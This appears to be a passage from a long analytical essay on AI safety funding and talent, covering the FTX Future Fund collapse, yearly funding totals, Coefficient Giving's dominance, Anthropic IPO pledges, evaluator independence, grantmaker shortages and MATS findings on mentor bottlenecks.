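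In September 2022 the Future Fund reported commitments of about $160 million across all causes. In early November FTX could not repay its customers. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. Many of those paid after about 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy, had to give the money back. It is unclear how much of the loss fell on AI safety, but its researchers may have kept less than the $32 million. A group that had hired staff in expectation of a promised grant became funding-constrained within a week, regardless of how much money other funders had.

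For the field as a whole, losing expected future funding mattered more than losing the Future Fund's current grants. The four main funders gave about $117 million to AI safety in 2022, a little over a quarter of it from the Future Fund. But the fund's founders had seemed likely to give billions over the following decades, and other funders had planned around that. Open Philanthropy's money came largely from Facebook shares, which had fallen steeply that year. After FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future while it set a higher standard for grants.

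### The squeeze of 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund was less financially secure. It gave away about $10 million in 2022, half of it for AI safety, and relied on individual donors for about half its income. At the end of that year it began to reject proposals it would previously have accepted. In August 2023 its managers told donors that the fund was unusually short of money and asked for about $2.7 million for the next six months. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to a limit.

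That is a small sum compared with Open Philanthropy's budget, but it would have paid for more than a hundred grants of the fund's median size. The independent researchers and career-changers who relied on such grants were most at risk from a higher funding bar. They had few alternatives, because the typical AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund was about ten times as large.

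The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for the previous year. The recipients included Redwood Research, FAR AI and the evaluation group that later became METR. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, also provided most of the money for Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that aimed to grant $5 million in its first round. So an established research group could find it easier to raise money in the same year that an independent researcher found it much harder.

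The claim in a 2023 forum post that alignment grantmaking was "funding limited" was probably true of small projects. It is harder to judge for the whole field, because Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars and was choosing how fast to spend them.

McAleese estimates that the number of people in the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the loss of FTX's money did not stop the field from growing for long. This is some evidence that money was not the only limit. But the estimates leave out researchers who gave up in 2023 and took other jobs, and the field might have grown faster with another large funder.

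### Yearly totals

The figures in this table for 2017, 2025 and 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and the rest from records and estimates of the main funders' grants.

| Year | Whose giving | Money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All donors | About $9 million |
| 2019 | Donors in effective altruism | About $40 million |
| 2022 | The four main funders | About $117 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving alone | Over $400 million |
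| 2026 | Coefficient Giving alone (planned) | Over $1 billion |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The later rows include only one funder, which understates the growth. They may also include more kinds of work as AI safety, which would overstate it. Large grants also often cover several years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to spend over five years. But funding grew more than fortyfold between 2017 and 2025, and no plausible correction would remove that growth.

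80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety by mid-2026. That figure is best read as an upper limit. Open Philanthropy had given about $307 million by 2023. Adding its giving for 2025 and half of its planned giving for 2026 brings the sum to about $1.2 billion. Other funders, and Open Philanthropy's giving in the years in between, would have to add up to about $3.8 billion for the total to reach $5 billion.

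These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, probably cost about $32 million in 2023, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The teams have grown a lot since, so they must now cost much more.

Philanthropic money has also grown faster than the workforce. In 2022 the four main funders gave about $290,000 for each of the 400 people McAleese counted. Coefficient's plan for 2026 comes to about $710,000 for each of 1,400 people. If the field has 3,000 people, the figure is only $330,000, although the 2022 count was probably too low as well. Coefficient's grantmakers say they could give more if they had more staff, which also suggests the field as a whole is no longer mainly short of money.

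### Why some projects stay short of money

Suppose one foundation gives $90 million of a field's $100 million, and several small funders give the rest. The foundation won't pay for public campaigns, so campaigners depend on $5 million from the small funders. If the foundation then doubles its giving, the field's total rises to $190 million, but the campaigners still have $5 million. If the new money also pushes up salaries by 20%, they can employ a sixth fewer people.

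A large funder's rejection can also deter smaller funders. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers about adverse selection, the risk that the proposals still seeking money are the ones other funders had good reason to reject. A small funder with little time may reasonably treat a rejection by Coefficient as a bad sign. But Coefficient might have said no because the project didn't fit its strategy, or because nobody had time to evaluate it properly. A small funder that doesn't know the reason may pass over a good project.

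In October 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It asked other funders to correct its blind spots and make new bets. Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient, also reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused the foundation of refusing to fund her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests.

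Her accusation is hard to test from outside. Coefficient may have refused because it thinks a pause in AI development is a bad goal, doubts that campaigning works, or doubts this particular group, and the group would be equally short of money in each case. It would be more informative to know how often independent funders support the projects Coefficient rejects, and how those projects turn out. A single foundation's judgement may be good on average, but few other funders can afford to correct its mistakes.

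### Anthropic's shares and pledges

New donors from AI companies could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and within two weeks the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell, so employees may have sold much less than $6 billion.

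Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Including shares that staff and others have yet to receive, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, roughly four times its February valuation.

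In March, Transformer valued the seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their wealth at $37.8 billion, about a third of the pledges' $112 billion value at the listing price. The prospectus shareholdings reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, and 80% of them at $83 each comes to $113 billion, close to the $112 billion figure.

Anthropic and its other staff will provide further money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds a 5% stake in the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which has not said when it will start giving the money away. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees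 pledge. TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, staff had pledged $23 billion in stock and Anthropic would add about $53 billion.

Much of the staff's giving may pass through donor-advised funds, in which an employee gives shares to a charity that keeps an account in the employee's name. The employee gets the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants from the account at any later time. The employee can't take the gift back, but American law sets no deadline for paying it out, whereas private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year.

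### The OpenAI Foundation

Most of OpenAI's charitable wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience, or protecting society against harm from AI.

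One board could therefore move a very large sum into AI safety without waiting for thousands of employees to decide, or spend nearly all of it on curing diseases. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. Just 1% of the lower figure would nearly match what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

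### How much will reach AI safety, and when

The founders' pledges are the least certain part. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, Canelakes reports. The founders have not decided how much to give, when, or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

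The wealth is also in shares rather than cash. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That fall cut TechCrunch's estimate of the charitable total, which leaves out the founders' pledges, from $156 billion to about $144 billion. Still, the comparison with FTX is limited. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity project and writes about charitable giving, argued that even if the whole industry collapsed, no court would take back gifts of shares that employees had honestly earned. Charities could lose future donations but would keep those they had already turned into cash.

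Most of the shares can't be sold yet. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of the rest can be sold by mid-May 2027, but the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of theirs. AI safety groups probably won't receive much of this money in 2026, and may not until 2028 if donors take time to choose whom to fund.

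AI safety will also compete with other causes for donations. According to the US Treasury Secretary, one of Anthropic's co-founders will give to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children. Anthropic's own charitable commitments so far include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help the organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of these is mainly for safety research. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending.

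AI safety may get more money from the new millionaires at Anthropic and OpenAI than it would from ordinary millionaires. 80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people at the two companies are concerned about AI safety, and Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism. But only about 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, so most of the company's new millionaires may have little to do with the movement.

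Open Philanthropy had taken AI risk seriously for years, yet by 2023 only about 12% of its giving had gone to AI safety. At the price on 23 November, the staff's pledged shares and Anthropic's additions were worth about $70 billion. The table applies 12% to this sum as a rough benchmark, along with a much lower and a much higher percentage.

| Share for AI safety | Years taken to give it | AI safety money per year |
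|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $70 million |
| 12% | 10 | $840 million |
| 30% | 5 | $4.2 billion |

The last figure is 60 times the first, even though every row uses the same share price and assumes that everyone keeps their promises. In the first case, the field would barely notice the money. In the middle case, Anthropic's staff would give nearly as much as Coefficient plans to give in 2026, which would be a huge change for the field.

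Kaufman argued that a donation made now is worth more if much more funding will arrive next year. For a group with a budget of $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would raise the budget by 10% this year but by only 1% next year. The argument is strongest for groups that could use the money to prepare for growth, and weakest for groups that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support, since these may be just as short of money next year.

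### Independence from the companies

Some of the groups most likely to attract this money exist to check the companies' work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

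This could affect even an honest reviewer, whose managers might choose a less awkward question to study or delay publishing a harsh result until after a grant decision. A group that keeps donated Anthropic shares would have an even more direct interest, because bad news about the company's models could reduce the value of the group's savings. It could avoid the problem with shares by selling them as soon as it receives them.

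METR has one of the stricter policies on money from AI companies. It told Transformer that it takes no money from these companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has usually been stricter than this. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees.

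Work that criticises the whole AI industry could remain short of money even as the field's total funding rises. Transformer expects that evaluators, alignment researchers and groups that design practical rules for AI will do well, and that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will probably get little. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares have a financial reason not to fund campaigns to halt AI development. They may also believe that such campaigns are a mistake, and many of them joined Anthropic because they thought it better to build the technology carefully than to leave it to others.

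Giving through an intermediary would help only a little. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and a recipient might feel less beholden to a pool of donors than to one Anthropic executive. But if many Anthropic employees gave this way, Coefficient would decide where even more of the field's money went. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

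Coefficient also has ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. An evaluator that wanted no connection to Anthropic would therefore have to refuse money from the field's largest funder as well as its newest ones. A $1 million donation from someone with no stake in AI could be far more valuable to such a group than you would expect from its small share of the field's total funding.

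## Grantmaker capacity as a limit on funding

Money reaches a research group only after someone has found the group, judged its plans and persuaded a foundation or donor to fund it. If too few people can do this, a new donor's $10 million may only add to the money already waiting to be granted.

### Applications, renewals and new projects

A grantmaker who receives an application has to judge both the project and the applicant. According to Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, this includes asking how the project is most likely to fail and when it could do harm. Grantmakers can also improve a proposal, for example by suggesting an extra hire or a larger budget for one part. They then write a recommendation for senior colleagues. Longview, a group that advises large donors, says in its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) that recommendations should rest on estimates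 of impact and cost-effectiveness, but that the investigation can be very brief where the case warrants it.

A renewal can be much quicker, because the grantmaker already knows the group and can see what it did with the last grant. Some renewals still take a long time because the grantmaker helps the group plan, hire or expand. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker, for instance, worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security. Renewals can also be large, and Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, more than double what the foundation had given it over the previous four years.

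Active grantmaking begins before there is an applicant. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that the grantmaker designs a project to fill an important gap, looks for a suitable founder, and tries to persuade that person to take the money and build it, usually in a form that suits the founder's strengths. The gaps Coefficient listed included software to catch attempts to steal a model's weights, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Good candidates often already have good jobs. Kim points out that a grantmaker may talk someone into applying, discover during the assessment that the person is a poor fit, and have to reject the application.

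Invented but plausible figures show how much the three kinds of work differ:

| Kind of grant | Staff hours | Size of grant | Hours per $1 million | Moved in a 1,500-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 40 | $10 million | 4 | $375 million |
| New application (with time spent on rejections) | 60 | $1 million | 60 | $25 million |
| Actively created project | 500 | $2 million | 250 | $6 million |

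The amount of money a grantmaker moves in a year is a poor measure of how useful the grantmaker is. A foundation would spend the most per staff member by only renewing grants. Moving staff to active grantmaking lowers spending per person, even if it does more good. Coefficient made this choice when it closed a call for proposals, partly to free staff to create new projects.

### The case for a shortage

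In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient could not always replace a candidate who declined an offer. It routinely hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended the deadline for the round then open because too few people had applied.

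Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient's AI policy team, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the number to perhaps 70 to 90. He called it a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes. If the first range is right, $1 billion a year comes to between $17 million and $33 million per grantmaker. Hazell also said that at Coefficient he had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. This is the most direct evidence of a shortage, although outsiders can't read the proposals to check whether they were good enough.

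The $30 million figure greatly overstates what a new grantmaker adds. Coefficient put the average across its catastrophic-risk teams at only somewhat over $10 million per grantmaker. A new hire also adds only the benefit of spending the money sooner if it would otherwise go out a year later. If a year's delay reduces what the money can achieve by a fifth, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth $6 million, still many times a grantmaker's salary. Funding projects that would otherwise never exist is worth more per dollar, but such projects would make up a much smaller part of the $30 million.

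In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, compared with $351 million in all of 2025. People who had applied in May can't have done much of that work. Coefficient had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It had also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The number of grantmakers therefore hadn't set a fixed limit on how much the foundation could give. Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint, which is plausible if the shortage now mostly affects projects that take a lot of work to create.

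### Why good groups still have room for money

The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replied to Muehlhauser's post that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. His examples, which he offered without much thought, included METR, the fellowship MATS and Apollo, which tests AI models. If he was right, one person could have quickly allocated $50 million.

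Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good group might still want money. It might be trying to depend less on Coefficient, or its next project might be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard for grants. It might also have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Only the last two are signs of too few grantmakers. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient will not help a group that wants other funders.

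Of these reasons, the standard for grants is the hardest to reconcile with unspent money. A foundation can reasonably turn down a useful project if it expects to find a better use for the money later, and Coefficient may well expect that. If so, it is holding the money partly by choice, and a new grantmaker adds less than Muehlhauser's figures suggest.

Alexander also asked why Coefficient couldn't copy SFF, which hires people for a month or two to read applications and recommend grants. He argued that either SFF's approach works, and Coefficient should be able to use it too, or it does harm, and SFF should stop. According to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round, with six recommenders on the main track and three on each of two others. That is about $1.7 million to $3.3 million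 per recommender.

Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient already supported many of SFF's grantees, that he knew of reasons to doubt some of the others, and that SFF almost entirely responded to applications. Zvi (2025), an SFF recommender, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had spent well over the required hours in two rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application.

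Alexander is more convincing on renewals and ordinary applications. Coefficient could pay temporary recommenders to work through its queue while its permanent staff worked on new projects. SFF's experience provides little evidence about whether temporary staff could do active grantmaking, since recruiting a founder can easily take longer than their contracts last. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell SFF why particular groups still lacked money, which would take little effort and help SFF avoid mistaking a delay for a negative judgment.

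### Whether the field has enough grantmakers already

The forum participant who estimated the field at 1,400 full-time equivalents was testing Muehlhauser's claim. With about 50 grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each one. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. The workload might be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and never apply for a grant.

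A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The participant wasn't persuaded, since that could be nearly anyone, and pointed out that if there were one grantmaker per worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. The participant is right that there can be too many grantmakers, but the figure of 28 workers per grantmaker is uncertain. With Hazell's range, a field of 1,400 workers has 23 to 47 per grantmaker, and a field of 3,000 has 50 to 100. The ratio also leaves out rejected applicants, who take up grantmakers' time without joining the workforce. Someone from outside the field thought it had rather few grantmakers compared with space technology, where specialists have to assess 75-page applications. The length of Coefficient's queue and the quality of the applications it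 rejects for lack of time would be better evidence than either comparison.

Several commenters asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and that a careful grantmaker assesses 40 a year and judges 80% correctly, while a quick one assesses 160 and judges 70% correctly. The careful grantmaker funds 16 good projects and 4 bad ones, and the quick one 56 good and 24 bad. If bad projects only waste money that would otherwise sit idle, quick assessment is much better. It is worse only if the harm from a bad project is more than twice the benefit from a good one.

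Grantmakers can therefore decide quickly on a study that would at worst be useless, but need to take more care over a political campaign that could make enemies. Coefficient has become much faster since the spring. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. But faster decisions don't remove the legal and administrative work, which one commenter observed rises with the number of grants, whatever their size. Another commenter cited the foundation's early grant to OpenAI as a reason for care.

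### Grantmaking or direct work

If there is plenty of money and few strong applicants, perhaps grantmakers should become researchers or founders. A commenter who had helped to start organisations thought that founding one usually does more good than getting other people to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and the best candidates are already doing something useful. Another said the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, and had seen too little evidence that it does.

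Active grantmaking could be worthwhile even with a low success rate. A grantmaker who creates one ten-person organisation a year matches the output of one full-time worker if just a tenth of the organisation's work is beyond what its staff would have done for the field anyway. This assumes the ten people would be about as productive as the grantmaker.

Little has been published about such successes. Muehlhauser reports strong results and says many of the founders came from outside Coefficient's usual network, but he doesn't name the organisations. The foundation's best-known early success is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the programme that became MATS. Some students were already running the programme as a side project, so the grant mainly shows the value of backing a small group early. A list of every project Coefficient tried to create, with the staff time each took and its outcome, would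 be much stronger evidence.

### Why hiring is slow

A rejected applicant later posted Coefficient's email about the May round, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied. This annoyed readers who remembered that the deadline had been extended for "insufficient applications". Both statements could be true if few of the 1,500 had what Coefficient wanted. The email said that the strongest candidates knew the field well, reasoned clearly about uncertain outcomes and proposed good projects of their own.

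Hazell thinks many bright applicants lack some of the traits grantmakers need. Grantmakers have to know a little about many subjects, judge people well, notice what nobody is working on, and explain their reasons to a busy superior. Kim adds that people who can see what the field lacks have usually worked in it for years and hold important jobs they don't want to leave. They may also be right to stay, since an experienced researcher who already leads a team would have to be a very good grantmaker for the field to gain from the move.

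Coefficient does hire beginners. Muehlhauser named four people who joined his team from university or graduate school and directed a great deal of grant money within 18 months. He said that the foundation could hire only a limited number of beginners before it needed more managers, and that managers' limited time was one reason it left posts empty instead of hiring the runner-up.

Judging by the earlier figures, managers' time seems a weak reason on its own for hiring slowly. Five hours a week comes to about 250 hours a year, enough for a manager to make roughly four grants of $1 million from new applications. A newcomer who moved even half of the $25 million in the table would easily make up for that. The risk of bad decisions is a better reason. Hazell explained that a research manager can check a junior colleague's paper before it is shared, but a busy manager can't so easily check whether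 a grantmaker has misjudged a founder. He also thought Coefficient had probably just been wrong to hire so slowly.

Grantmaking teams have still grown quickly from a small base. Hazell cited a figure that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022. By comparing staff lists from the ends of 2022 and 2025, he estimated that programme staff had grown by a further factor of 2 to 2.5. Together, these figures imply that the staff grew four- to fivefold in six years. Coefficient plans to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024.

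Longview grew from four grantmakers in early 2025 to ten in January 2026. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025) says that six of them worked on AI and four on nuclear weapons. Longview had about 25 staff in total in spring 2026 and planned to have more than 35 by the end of the year, according to *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* (2026). It advised on more than $70 million of giving in 2025 and aimed for about $200 million in 2026, so it expected the giving it advised on to grow faster than its staff.

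### Ways to need fewer grantmakers

A funder can regrant, which means giving money to another organisation that chooses the final recipients. OpenAI did this with $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI left the selection process unchanged, so its money paid for more of the projects the institute had vetted. This saves the funder a great deal of work as long as the institute has more good proposals than it can afford.

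Regranting also suits small grants, because a training organisation may already know the applicants. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants from BlueDot Impact, mostly to people on its courses and often for a few hundred dollars of computing. BlueDot now makes larger grants too, and says one of its programmes has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, or about $63,000 each. Spending $1 billion at that size would take nearly 16,000 grants, so small regrants can fund work that Coefficient misses but can't absorb much of its money.

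Part-time panels can handle larger sums. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, lets donors read applications and most evaluations before they commit any money. Donors can then let an evaluator they trust distribute their money, and the evaluator receives 2% of it. Its developers' earlier methods helped SFF and Lightspeed Grants distribute more than $100 million. Paying evaluators by the sum they attract should bring in people who would not take a full-time job at a foundation. It could also reward those who are good at impressing donors, unless donors check how past recommendations turned out.

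Foundations can save more time by giving established groups general operating support, which the groups can spend as they see fit. The foundation judges the group as a whole and doesn't have to approve each new project. A three-year grant also replaces three yearly decisions with one, but the foundation is then slower to notice when a group is doing badly. In 2024 Open Philanthropy used general operating support to build up another grantmaker, Longview. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records $15.2 million for Longview's operating costs. Longview could then advise donors whom Open Philanthropy's own staff had no time to help.

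Public evaluations would let many donors use one person's work. Zvi's list of nonprofits is a good example, but such efforts can be fragile. Zvi (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that he had no time to update the list that year. Manifund's *Trace* collects public records of AI safety grants, which are easier to keep current than opinions but don't show how well the projects went. Evaluators may also be reluctant to publish their most serious doubts about a group, and if many donors follow the same list, they will all make the same mistakes. Alexander is trying to model parts of the evaluator's job, and perhaps one day automate them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, he asked knowledgeable readers how much they valued each of about 80 achievements in AI safety.

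None of these methods helps much with active grantmaking, which takes the most time. Kim suggests dividing it between people who work out what the field needs, people who turn those needs into plans, and people who find someone to carry out each plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays outsiders $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, and tries to find a leader if the proposer doesn't want the job. Buying proposals could save foundations a lot of time on design, but it would help less with persuading someone to run the project, since an able founder may not want to carry out a stranger's plan.

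Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for ambitious AI safety initiatives. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* quotes offers of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The call should save some of the time that grantmakers spend looking for founders, who are scarce, but Coefficient's staff still have to decide which applicants to trust with the money.

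## Mentors and senior researchers

Junior researchers need experienced mentors as well as funding. Many people who hire for AI safety organisations think these mentors are scarcer than money or newcomers. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors for ten weeks to three months. MATS has interviewed employers twice and publishes figures on its mentors and applicants.

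### What a mentor supplies

A mentor often helps most before the work starts, when a researcher is choosing a question. Beginners tend to pick questions that are too big for one project, that someone has already answered, or whose answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". In a report on its late 2025 interviews, MATS described it as perhaps the most essential skill in technical work and the hardest to cultivate.

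Mentors catch mistakes during a project. A junior researcher who misreads a result in the second week may build on that mistake until the tenth if nobody else looks at the data.

Afterwards, the mentor can vouch for the junior. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references were nearly useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to a reference from a known safety researcher who had worked with the candidate. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts of applicants, found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. But these references were only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows, so selectors may trust them more than they should.

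In a survey of an earlier cohort, 61% of fellows told MATS that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor.

### How many people one mentor can supervise

Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week for supervision and divides them equally. A person who gets h hours a week does a fraction of the work they could do with unlimited guidance:

fraction = h ÷ (h + a)

Here *a* is the amount of guidance at which a person works at half their potential. It might be two hours a week for a beginner and half an hour for someone fairly independent.

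| | Team of 5 (4 hours each) | Team of 20 (1 hour each) |
|---|---|---|
| Each beginner works at | 67% | 33% |
| Each independent person works at | 89% | 67% |

Quadrupling the number of beginners only doubles the team's output, so each beginner does half as much. But 20 independent people get as close to their potential as five beginners do. An employer with one overworked manager therefore has a strong reason to hire people who need little help.

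The numbers above are invented, but real team sizes vary about as much. According to MATS, the median fellow in its winter 2024–25 cohort shared a mentor with two others. One co-author on its 2024 interview study thought one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. The companies can presumably run such large teams because they hire people who already work well alone.

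### Two rounds of interviews

MATS began its first study to check a common claim in the field, that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* found the claim only partly true. It mostly applied to mid-sized organisations whose leaders were short of time, and even there people skills often mattered more than research vision. Most smaller groups had formed around a founder with plenty of ideas.

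"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorts researchers into three types. Connectors join theory to experiment and open new lines of research, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute but are at their best managing people and projects.

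For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. This time MATS concluded that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations.

| Type | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
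| Connectors | Few organisations wanted one, unless the person had a strong record | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Iterators | First choice of AI companies and small groups | Still the strong preference |
| Amplifiers | First choice of groups with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance |

Employers expected Connectors to become more valuable because AI tools would take over much of the routine experimental work. Some of the change may come from a new definition. In 2024 a Connector was someone who linked theory and experiment, while the 2025 report describes a much rarer person who creates an entirely new research paradigm. Kidd, who guided both studies, instead expects Amplifiers to be the most wanted type within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not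 formally checked.

The rankings reflect how many people of each type organisations want, which can differ from how much one more hire of that type is worth. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the 2024 report, saying that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The co-author replied that an organisation needs fewer managers than Iterators even if each manager is worth several Iterators. Some interviewees had asked for 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, but one more Amplifier could easily be worth more to them than one more Iterator. Another reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The answers leave out people who would start new organisations.

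Neither report gives counts for most of its findings, so readers can't tell whether a view came from 20 people or four. MATS chose the organisations. In 2025 one person conducted and analysed every interview, and few of the interviews were about governance. MATS also depends on donors who believe that AI safety is short of talent. But a programme that trains juniors has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb them, so this finding is more believable.

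### From few supervisors to juniors without jobs

In MATS's account of hiring in 2025, senior staff can each supervise only a few people, so organisations hire candidates who need almost no guidance. Because they can't risk mistakes, they prefer people a trusted colleague has worked with. Juniors who have finished a fellowship but still need guidance don't get jobs, so they don't gain the experience that would make them independent.

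Kidd similarly said that once an organisation reaches a certain size, it considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they could soon manage others.

A shortage of supervisors could plausibly make employers picky, but this is hard to prove because a glut of good applicants would have the same effect, as the job-seeker Nick argued. Jobs that stay empty at organisations with money are better evidence. Kidd says hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need, but applicants fall short of their standard. Some large organisations described a different problem to MATS. They clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them, and another mentor would not change that.

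MATS's alumni don't seem to fit the last part of the story. According to MATS, 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Kidd said this share includes some independent researchers living on grants, who have no employer to supervise them. MATS also warns in its 2026 analysis that more successful alumni are more likely to answer its survey. Zurek thinks MATS's prestige may help it place people in jobs better than most fellowships. She doubts the share is much above 80% across all late-stage fellowships, and thinks it may well be lower, particularly for short or remote ones.

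### More fellows than openings

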